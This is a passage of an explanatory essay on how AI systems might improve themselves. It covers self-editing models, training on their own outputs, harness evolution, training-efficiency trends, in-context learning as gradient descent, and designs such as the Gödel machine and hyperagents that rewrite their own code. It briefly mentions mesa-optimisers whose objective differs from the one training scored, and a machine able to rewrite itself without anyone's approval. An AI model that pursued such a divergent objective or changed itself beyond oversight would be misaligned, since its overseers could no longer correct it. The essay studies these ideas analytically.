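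The learning rate belongs to L, so the model did control a small part of the learning algorithm in this experiment. But it could only choose from a list of options, and only for a very short run. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's self-edits supply data and settings to a fixed rule for updating the weights.

Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to fine-tune and test a model each time, so testing the 250 self-edits in a round one after another would take two to three hours. This is much faster than training a large model from scratch, but far slower than checking an answer. The gains also diminished after the second round. When the model learned a series of passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, a common problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

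### Why a model's own outputs are not enough

The Darwin Gödel Machine checked its work against software tests, SEAL against reference answers, and AlphaGo Zero against the rules of Go. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why such checks matter. If a successor's only objective is to reproduce the current model's outputs, a perfect successor only matches the current model. In practice it will differ slightly because it trains on a limited sample, but nothing makes those differences improvements.

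Suppose a model gets a certain yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and repeatedly trains on random samples of its own answers. On average, 60% of the sampled answers are correct, so the next model is no better on average. After many rounds, chance will leave the model always giving the same answer, which has a 60% probability of being right. Accuracy instead rises towards 100% if a checker removes the wrong answers before each round, or if a filter keeps only the answer the model gives most often. But on a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, keeping only the most common answer drives accuracy towards zero.

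Zenil and colleagues also work out what a little outside data can do. Suppose a fraction α of the training data in each round comes from outside and the rest from the model. Each round then removes a fraction α of the remaining difference between the model and the outside data. After t rounds, the share of the original difference that is left is

β_t = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_t)

If the outside share α is always 10%, about 35% is left after ten rounds. If α is zero, all of it stays. If α shrinks towards zero slowly enough, β_t still goes to zero. For example, with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, β_t is 1/(t + 1). The paper therefore corrects the stronger claim that α has to stay above some minimum.

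This argument applies to a model that just copies itself, so it doesn't establish the broader claim that AI can't improve by training on its own outputs. Most self-training methods select among the outputs before training on them. In one standard recipe, which Chen and colleagues trace to a method called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems and is then fine-tuned on the attempts that reach the known correct answer. This selection adds information about which of the model's outputs are right.

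The model can sometimes even do the selection itself, since recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one. Chen and colleagues describe Self-Verified Distillation, which starts from questions without answers, has the model check its own solutions, and still improves its mathematics, science and coding. This is compatible with Zenil and colleagues' argument, because checking a solution is a different test from measuring how likely the model was to write it. But self-checking can't remove a mistake that the model consistently approves, so I expect it to stop producing improvements sooner than checking against known answers would.

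The outside check also doesn't have to be a person. Zenil and colleagues point out that a fully automated system could run experiments, read instruments or submit proofs to a proof checker. Even a reliable check doesn't guarantee success. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Lin in which a model trained on code with a verifiable reward improved at first, then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

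### Where the loops level off

*StudyBench* (2026) tested whether running such loops for longer helps. It compared five ways for Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to learn from textbooks and then solve olympiad problems. Three trained the weights, and two changed only the text given to the model when it runs. None of the five kept improving. ACE, one of the text-based methods, improved only during the first 8.5 GPU hours and stayed level for the remaining 54. Two of the weight-training methods peaked and then declined, one of them over 614 GPU hours.

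Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. *TransHarness* (2026) writes the gain from a new harness as

gain = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

where p₀ is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that the new harness fixes, and q is the share of successes that it breaks. Suppose an edit fixes 20% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. Starting from 50%, it gains 5 points. Starting from 80%, it loses 4. So as a system improves, its edits have to get more reliable just to keep helping. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) makes a related point as a theorem. If the score can't exceed 100%, the gains from all future rounds can't add up to more than the room that is left.

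These formulas limit the score on one benchmark, not the system's abilities, because someone can always write a harder benchmark. The harder tasks in Zhou's experiments are better evidence about abilities. Zhou had a frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrite its own harness for several text-based games. Its progress rose by 39 points on BabyAI, 33 on Crafter, 25 on TextWorld and 15 on MiniHack. On NLE, which is based on the very difficult game NetHack, it didn't improve, even though it had plenty of room to. Zhou's explanation is that the model wasn't capable enough and the game gave it too little useful feedback about which changes helped.

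These two causes can be hard to tell apart. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a fine-tuning loop that stalled at 55.0 on a reading benchmark. The paper attributes the stall to limited feedback, since the loop received only one overall score and had already tried the obvious changes to its data and settings. Better feedback might have kept it improving. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) similarly found that extra rounds of harness editing help only if the model proposing the edits can diagnose what went wrong. It also found that weaker models were harder to improve by editing their harnesses, so better feedback would probably let improvement continue for longer, but not indefinitely.

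Further training can run into the same limit. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), small-scale training of this kind mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. Once the model does those things nearly every time, more of the same training improves it little. This may be less true of much larger training runs, which can also use more varied tasks.

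A harness can still make new things possible for the same weights. *Audit the Scaffold* gives the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation, and can then check fixes that it couldn't check before. But how much a harness helps depends a lot on the model inside it, as Zhang and colleagues found when they took the harness that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put other models in it:

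| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

With the starting harness, the three models scored about the same. With the evolved one, they were up to 26.5 points apart, and the newer Claude model did better than the one that had written the harness. A harness that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred less well, giving the two Claude models only about one extra point each. But on SWE-bench, after 80 rounds of rewriting, replacing the model added 9.5 points without any further work on the harness. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system, and suggest that a future version could also rewrite its own training script and update the model. They left this out because training such models takes so much computation.

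## Improving the training procedure

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future agent might rewrite a model's training script, which would change L. How this helps later models depends on which part of the procedure the rewrite improves.

The *learning rule* is the mathematics of training: the architecture, the objective, the optimiser, and settings such as the step size. Changing it produces different weights and sometimes a different learned algorithm, as adding weight decay did for the modulo-113 network.

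The *implementation* is the software that carries out this mathematics on real chips. It includes *kernels*, small programs that perform operations such as multiplying matrices, and the scheme for dividing the work among thousands of chips. A better implementation produces much the same weights sooner or on fewer chips. The possible improvement is limited, because a chip can only do so many operations a second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can't be made more than twice as fast.

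The *inputs* are the training data and, for reinforcement learning, the practice environments, which are automatically scored tasks such as repairing software so that it passes tests. Better inputs can change what a model learns as well as how quickly it learns. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering bad text out of the data is probably a one-time gain, while developers may be able to keep adding practice environments, perhaps with AI systems helping to design them.

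Some changes fit more than one category. Doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision, for instance, is mostly an implementation change, but it also changes the weights slightly.

### What a fourfold gain buys

In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave an example of how a company can benefit from more efficient training. Suppose a model takes 100 units of computation to train, and somebody finds a method that needs only a quarter as much. The company can now train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a better model that would have taken 400 units with the old method. It could also train four models of the original quality, each with a different change, and learn more about what to try next.

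The gain may not be the same for every size of run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function f(C), where C is the computation that the old method uses. The new method matches the old one's result with

C / f(C)

Brown's example assumes that f(100) and f(400) are both 4. If f(400) were 8, the company could get the better model for 50 units.

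Cunningham and colleagues estimate that quadrupling a model's training computation adds about nine points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the much more recent Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. A fourfold gain in efficiency therefore doesn't make a model four times as capable, and the next nine points would take another factor of four.

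Most researchers measure training computation by counting arithmetic operations. By that measure, a faster kernel doesn't raise training efficiency, because the chips do the same operations in less time. A developer who pays for chips by the hour saves money whether the chips do fewer operations or do them faster, so some of the results below are given in hours instead.

### Learning rules that machines found

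In 2016, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser with a small neural network that used each weight's gradient to compute how far to move that weight (*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*). They trained this optimiser by having it train other networks and adjusting it so that those networks' errors fell faster. It beat standard optimisers on problems similar to those it was trained on. But it no longer worked when they changed the simple function that each artificial neuron in the networks being trained applies to its input.

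The obvious remedy was to train learned optimisers more, and on more varied problems. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months, or over 300 years of one chip's time, to train an optimiser called VeLO. They reported that VeLO, without tuning, often trained networks faster than a well-tuned version of Adam, the standard choice. Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on an independent set of tasks and found that it did need tuning for each problem and wasn't faster than its competitors. So six years of work on learned optimisers hadn't clearly produced a better general-purpose optimiser.

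A later search went better, partly because it changed the objective rather than the optimiser. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, looked for a rule that tells a game-playing agent what to learn from its experience. In outline, the search repeats these steps:

1. Many agents play many different games, each with its own weights.
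2. A separate network, the meta-network, takes in an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards. It puts out targets, which are the values that the agent's predictions and action probabilities should move towards.
3. An ordinary optimiser adjusts the agent's weights to bring it closer to the targets.
4. An outer optimiser adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained on its targets win more reward.

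The finished meta-network is the new learning rule, and researchers can use it to train agents from scratch. A rule that the search found on 57 Atari games beat earlier rules on those games, including the one used to train MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. It also did better than published methods on ProcGen, a set of games that the search hadn't used. When the researchers repeated the search with 103 environments, the resulting rule did better on most of their other tests.

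This is progress on L by machine, and the rule generalised to new games much better than the 2016 optimiser did to new networks. However, people designed the search, and it stayed the same throughout. A better game-playing agent also can't improve the meta-network's design, for the same reason that AlphaGo Zero couldn't have built KataGo.

### Faster training code

Language models can themselves work on L, and their clearest results so far are in implementation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program. It runs and automatically scores each new version, then draws on the better ones for further proposals. Chen and colleagues list it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development.

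One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini, Google's language model. The kernel has to cut large matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tile size, using half of the shapes to guide the search. The other half were used to test the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the engineers' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

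The gap between 23% and 1% is easy to explain. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than 5%. Cunningham and colleagues give the general formula for a procedure with two necessary steps whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is the efficiency of the whole procedure, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the steps. Suppose each step uses 50 units of resources. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, and further work on that step cannot bring the total below 50. If AI systems are much better at improving some steps than others, progress could speed up for a while and then stall because of the remaining steps. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is quick. For example, a short run shows whether a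 new kernel is faster and still gives the right answers, while checking a new architecture takes much longer.

Anthropic's test of training code has shown much larger improvements. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible. According to Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

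Because the task stayed the same, the comparison between models shows that within a year Claude went from achieving less than a person does in a day's work on this problem to achieving far more. It doesn't show that Claude could make Anthropic's training 52 times cheaper. Code that anybody can speed up 52-fold must have been very inefficient, while engineers have already spent years improving the code that trains commercial models. The task also measures only running time, so it tests implementation and is little evidence of whether the model could find a better learning rule.

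Brown gives an example closer to production. Getting Claude to run on a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. When Anthropic started using AMD's chips in 2026, Claude Mythos did the job in three days and wrote or adapted almost all the kernels. This account comes from a company selling shares. The port alone doesn't make training more efficient, but it lets the company use the new chips sooner, which raises T in θ = L(D, T).

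### Agents that tune a small language model

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent more freedom in his nanochat project, which trains small language models from scratch. He measures progress by how long a machine with eight H100 chips takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. In early 2026, he let a coding agent edit the training script for a 12-layer model, test each edit with a short training run, and keep the edit if the model's error on held-out text fell.

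In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), these changes worked in combination and also helped a 24-layer model, cutting the time to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project, and a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours.

These gains came mostly from the learning rule. The first round's gains came largely from better settings, though Karpathy had already tuned the model carefully. The second round also added new connections to the architecture, but people had worked on that public project for a long time, so the agent was partly applying their ideas. The 11% improvement is also modest compared with earlier progress. Willison quotes Karpathy reporting a time of 3.04 hours at the end of January, only weeks earlier.

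In the public project, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible, again on eight H100s. Between June 2024 and 2025 the record fell from 45 minutes to under three. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counts four recent contributions credited to agents as of April 2026.

METR estimates that each further 1% improvement to the speedrun now takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget above which people get more improvement for the money than the agent does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the agents' horizons reached the low four figures, compared with about $250,000 for all the human effort on the speedrun. So the agents were better value only for budgets up to about what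 people would need for one more 1% improvement. METR's tests included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but no later models, so the result may already be out of date.

In these cases, agents find many easy improvements quickly but run out of them sooner than people do. This looks a lot like the way gains from harness edits level off.

### How fast training efficiency has improved

People and machines together have raised training efficiency very quickly, but nobody knows exactly how quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is a gain of nearly 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and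 Genewein and colleagues cite a newer analysis of benchmark scores that gives about 6x.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress at around 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, when it includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher estimate by looking only at models that reached some level of capability with less computation than any earlier model.

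| Source | Improvement per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3x | Initial training on text, 2012 to 2023 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3x to 6x | Range of published estimates |
| Epoch AI | About 10x | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | About 60x | Cheapest model yet at each level of capability |

Over three years, 3x a year compounds to a factor of 27, and 10x a year compounds to a factor of 1,000.

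All of these estimates are limited because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and because a model can do well on benchmarks without being as good at real work. The statistical approach also has to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger budgets, since models got both year after year. In his article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the 2024 estimate's lead author, concedes that the earlier method wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. One critic's correction would make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

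GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's training should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two models' learning rules don't look nearly that different.

Better data could explain part of the improvement. Developers used to train on fairly raw web pages. They now filter the text heavily and add a lot of material that other models have written for training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled version of a larger model called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of the computation to train, excluding the computation used to train BERT itself. Distillation helps a developer catch up with existing models, but it does much less for a developer who wants to surpass them all, because no better model is available to learn from.

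### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The other explanation is that some improvements to L help more in larger runs. Ho and colleagues considered this in 2024 but left it out of their main model because the effect appeared negligible in their data. Gundlach and colleagues tested the explanation by training networks themselves.

They started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the combined gain was smaller than the individual gains suggested. Multiplying them together, including the switch to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that many language models used before 2017, but the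 combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Brown told investors that Anthropic's efficiency gains stack. They may, but a company can't establish that by testing each one separately.

Then they trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage grew because its error fell faster as computation increased.

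The algebra is short. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = k · C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If a is 70% of b, the exponent is 0.3, and a thousand times more computation makes the gain about eight times larger. Nobody has to discover anything new for this to happen.

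Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. They attribute it to three sources:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352x |
| A better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7x |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally. For runs of 10^16 operations, however, they estimate progress over the whole period at perhaps 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over ten years.

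This complicates the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, and Genewein and colleagues still describe gains in training efficiency that way. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a couple of large changes produced most of the gains, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But those changes became so valuable only because companies kept spending more on computation. A system that had invented the Transformer but had only a small laboratory's chips would have gained far less from it.

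The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year but always uses the same method, a *mixture of experts*, which is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. The method's efficiency would seem to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, if the mixture of experts is always twice as efficient as the ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend into a future without more chips would be counting on gains that require more chips.

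The direction of this finding seems much more reliable than its size. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the 2023 budget is about 10^22, so the extrapolation covers a factor of over 100,000. A small error in the LSTM's curve would change the result a lot, and better settings might have improved the LSTMs' performance. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and post-training. Still, training runs that vary one thing at a time are better evidence on this question than a statistical model of published systems, because scale and date rise together in those systems.

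It is less clear what this implies for self-improvement with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes somewhat different figures from the same research. On those figures, holding every run at 10^18 operations would have lengthened the time that efficiency takes to double from about 7 months to about 13, and nearly all of the remaining progress would still have come from the switch to Transformers. That suggests slower progress once the number of chips stops increasing. However, Forethought notes that today's much larger compute budgets may have made possible improvements that nobody could have noticed before. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods that suit growing budgets because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of methods. Models of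 how fast a feedback loop could run use estimates of training efficiency directly, so their results are subject to the same uncertainty.

### Why small tests can mislead

Researchers usually try out ideas on small models because they can run many more tests that way. Karpathy's agent could hardly have tried 700 changes in two days on a large model. But these tests measure f(C) at a small C, and the developer wants to know its value at a large C.

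The best setting sometimes changes with model size. Nanochat's *batch size*, the amount of text it processes before each adjustment of the weights, was about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), a value tuned on the 12-layer model. According to a guide to the project hosted by Mintlify, a 26-layer model did better with a million tokens, which cut its training time by about 5%. Karpathy's 20 changes did carry over from 12 layers to 24, which is encouraging, but both models are tiny by commercial standards.

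A more wasteful mistake involved the balance between network size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used experiments to work out how to divide a growing amount of computation between a larger network and more text, and advised using most of it for the larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the networks in the earlier experiments. The two recipes perform about equally well in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, so more experiments of that size would hardly have exposed the problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of training reached by 2023, following the older advice would have wasted nearly three quarters of the computation.

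A change that improves small training runs can even make large ones worse. Forethought cites a paper which argues that filtering the training data helps small runs but that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter. The opposite error, rejecting a change that would help only in large runs, is harder to catch. The Transformer's advantage was fairly modest in the smallest runs, and some future architecture might do worse than the current one in every small test but better in a large run. An agent that keeps only the edits that help a 12-layer model would reject that architecture.

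Developers can reduce the risk by testing a change at several sizes and checking whether the gain grows, shrinks or stays level. They can then extend the trend to the full-sized run, though extrapolation can still fail, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. These tests also take a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A more capable AI researcher might need fewer experiments because it would choose them better. But testing an idea whose value depends on scale would still mean paying for some large runs and waiting for them to finish.

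## Systems whose training taught them to learn

In the systems described so far, the learning algorithm L does all the learning, and the learned algorithm f_θ only uses the result. Some trained systems also learn while people use them. If a prompt contains a few news reports, with those about sport marked "blip" and those about politics marked "blop", a language model will usually mark the next one correctly, even though its weights have not changed. Its f_θ is therefore also a learning algorithm, so a claim that the system "got better at learning" could be about either f_θ or L.

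To sort out such cases, it helps to ask what the change alters, what has to run again before the change has any effect, and whether the gain carries over to new tasks.

Researchers call improvement from examples in the input, with no change to the weights, *in-context learning*. One way to produce it is *meta-learning*, which means training a system to learn. In a simple version, an outer procedure repeats four steps:

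1. It makes up a new task, with a few solved examples and one unsolved case.
2. The network reads all of this and answers the unsolved case.
3. The optimiser adjusts the weights so that the answer would have been slightly better.
4. The procedure throws the task away and makes up another.

Because no task repeats, remembering old answers doesn't help. The weights that score well are the ones that make the network work out each task's rule from its examples. The outer procedure stops when training ends, but the network carries out this inner procedure again whenever it gets new examples. Commercial language models mostly start by learning to predict the next word of ordinary text rather than by training on such tasks, and in-context learning appears as a by-product.

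In the earlier notation, suppose the input consists of some examples C and a question x, so the answer is f_θ(C, x). If C is fixed and x varies, f_θ(C, ·) is itself a small program for answering one kind of question. The network produces this program from C, much as L produces f_θ from D.

### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

Researchers know exactly what the inner procedure is for one very simple kind of task, linear regression, which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). The network has to work out the numbers by which a hidden rule multiplies its inputs. With a single input, the rule is y = wx, and the network sees N examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) but not w.

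An ordinary program could start from w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the average squared error. With step size η, this gives

w₁ = (η/N)(x₁y₁ + … + x_N y_N)

Its answer to a new question x is then w₁x, or

(η/N)[(x₁x)y₁ + … + (x_N x)y_N]

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other positions in the input, can compute this sum. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each example, then adds up the examples' "values", weighting each by how well its key matches the query. If the query is x, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the yᵢ, this total is the sum above without the factor η/N, which another of the layer's matrices supplies. The layer therefore gives the same answer as gradient descent but doesn't store w₁.

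Suppose the hidden rule is y = 3x, the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the question is x = 4, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent gives w₁ = 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, so its answer is 3 × 4 = 12. The attention layer computes matches of 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8, adds 4 × 3 + 8 × 6 to get 60, and multiplies that by 0.2, which also gives 12.

The step size η is part of θ, not the prompt, and the outer training sets it to whatever works best on average. If the examples are instead (2, 6) and (4, 12), the rule is still y = 3x, but the same η gives w₁ = 12 and an answer of 48. The inner learner can handle a value of w that didn't appear in training, but it does badly when the inputs are much larger than the ones it trained on.

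This shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training produces them, von Oswald and his colleagues trained a single layer on a stream of random tasks, each with ten inputs and ten examples. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights closely matched the ones they had worked out by hand. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights did just as well, and the trained layer got worse in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs became larger. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for a single layer of this type and regression data, the best weights carry out one step of gradient descent.

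The result depends on this layer leaving out a step of standard attention, which turns the matches into positive shares that add up to one. A single standard layer couldn't match gradient descent in the experiments, although two attention heads together can roughly cancel the difference. Networks with several of the simplified layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a modified gradient descent that also transforms the inputs.

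The examples alter only the temporary values inside the network. Only the network has to run again, and it needs the examples in its input each time. The ability carries over to new linear rules, within the range of inputs that the outer training covered.

### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

In 2019 Hubinger and others named the two levels. They define an optimiser as anything that searches for options that score well on some objective. The *base optimiser* is the one developers run during training. If training produces a network that itself optimises, that network is a *mesa-optimiser*. For the regression layer, the base optimiser is Adam, and the mesa-optimiser is the gradient step the layer takes on the examples.

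Adam and the inner step also have different objectives. Adam reduces the error on the unsolved case, averaged over many tasks, while the inner step reduces the error on the solved examples in one prompt. These objectives usually agree, because a rule that fits the examples will normally answer the question. But if one of the examples has a wrong answer, the inner step will fit that too. Hubinger and his co-authors were mainly worried about a more serious version of this mismatch, in which a capable system pursues an objective different from the one its training scored it on.

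A learned algorithm doesn't have to be a mesa-optimiser. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku looks up answers in its table of last digits. A mesa-optimiser also doesn't necessarily improve itself. The regression layer finds a better w for each prompt, but its step size doesn't change between prompts. To make the layer learn better from examples, developers have to change θ, which normally means more outer training.

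### Do language models learn this way?

Researchers understand gradient descent well, so it would be convenient if large language models ran it on their prompts. One result seems to support the idea that they do. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that putting text in a transformer's context has exactly the same effect on its output as removing the text and changing some weights. For example, if an attention layer outputs 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the next layer multiplies by a weight of 5, the result with the context is 15. The network could produce the same result without the context if the weight were 7.5. The proof extends this to matrices and gives the smallest change of weights that works.

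The equivalence is correct, but it can't show that a model is learning, because it also holds for any text and for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The hardware never carries out the update, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. A different question would generally need a different update, so no single new set of weights holds what the model has learned. Dherin and colleagues also write the updates as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way if one may choose the objective afterwards. Their stronger evidence comes from small transformers that learn linear functions, as in the regression experiments.

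Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked at a real language model, LLaMA-7B, and found several reasons for doubt:

- The earlier experiments trained networks directly on regression tasks, whereas LLaMA-7B learned from ordinary text.
- At LLaMA-7B's size, the handmade solution would need more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its matrices to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.
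- Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. LLaMA-7B's outputs depended heavily on the order of the examples in its prompt, and more so than when an optimiser fine-tuned it on them in different orders.
- Fine-tuning on eight examples gave only 42% accuracy at sorting news reports by topic, and 512 examples raised this to 69%. In-context learning did comparably well with far fewer.

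Shen and colleagues also compared the ten words that the model considered most likely after in-context learning with the ten after fine-tuning, and found little overlap. But two fine-tuning runs with different settings usually had little overlap with each other as well, so this is weak evidence that in-context learning differs from gradient descent. The researchers couldn't test every part of the network that might contain an inner learner, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Still, the order effect and the small number of examples make a simple version of the hypothesis unlikely.

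LLaMA-7B picks up a task quickly, which suggests that the examples may work partly by identifying the task, rather than by teaching the model how to do it. Some direct evidence fits this. According to *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), several groups have found that language models represent the identity of a task as a single list of numbers, called a *task vector* or *function vector*. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how researchers can take such a vector from a model that has just read some examples and insert it while the model processes a different prompt. The model then does the task even though the new prompt contains no examples. This evidence isn't conclusive, because such a vector could also hold a rule that the model has only just worked out.

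In-context learning could contribute more to self-improvement if it can build new abilities, because it may then replace some training. If it mostly selects among abilities that training has already put in the weights, longer prompts will soon stop helping. LLaMA-7B is small and old, so the evidence from it is a poor guide to how much the models of 2026 can learn in context.

### The Gödel machine

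In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is at the opposite extreme, because its program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It starts with an initial way of acting, a formal description of its own code, hardware and surroundings, and a formula for scoring its performance. Alongside its normal work, it searches through mathematical proofs. It switches to a new version of its code when it finds a proof that switching now would score higher than keeping the current version and continuing the search.

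The machine compares each rewrite with continuing the search, so it would reject one that helps now but makes the program worse at finding future rewrites. It therefore needs no separate program to supervise how it improves itself, and no third program to supervise that one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe this as all the higher levels collapsing into one.

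A rewrite can therefore alter anything, and the distinction between L and f_θ seems to disappear. The new code takes effect immediately, and the proof replaces any test of whether the gain carries over, at least as far as the formal description is accurate. The difficulty is in finding the proof first. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that no general method can decide for every possible rewrite whether it is an improvement. The machine would pass over good changes that it couldn't prove to be good, which for anything as complicated as a large neural network would probably be nearly all of them. Nobody has built a practically useful machine of this kind.

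Even a working Gödel machine would still face the second question if it relied on a trained network. Because it can rewrite all of its own code without anyone's approval, it could replace its optimiser in an instant, but it would still have to run the new optimiser to get better weights.

### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

Recent agents test changes to themselves by experiment instead of proving them beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine let a coding agent rewrite its own harness, but the step that decided what to change stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program containing a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The language model inside it and the scoring of new agents stay fixed. In the main experiments, so does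 the rule for choosing which agents to develop further.

The system ran five times on two tasks together. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The other was to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, which are formulas that score its movements during training. On new papers, the best agent from a typical run scored 71%, against 63% for an existing reviewing agent. The starting agent scored 0% only because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning to format answers correctly.

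The robot task is an odd mixture of the two algorithms. A reward function is part of a learning algorithm because it sets the objective, so the hyperagent was changing the learning algorithm of a small robot controller, and testing each reward required a training run. The agents practised writing rewards that made the robot walk forward, then had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible. A reward that measured height scored 0.348, because the robot learned to stand tall. The evolved agents scored 0.372 and nearly always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump.

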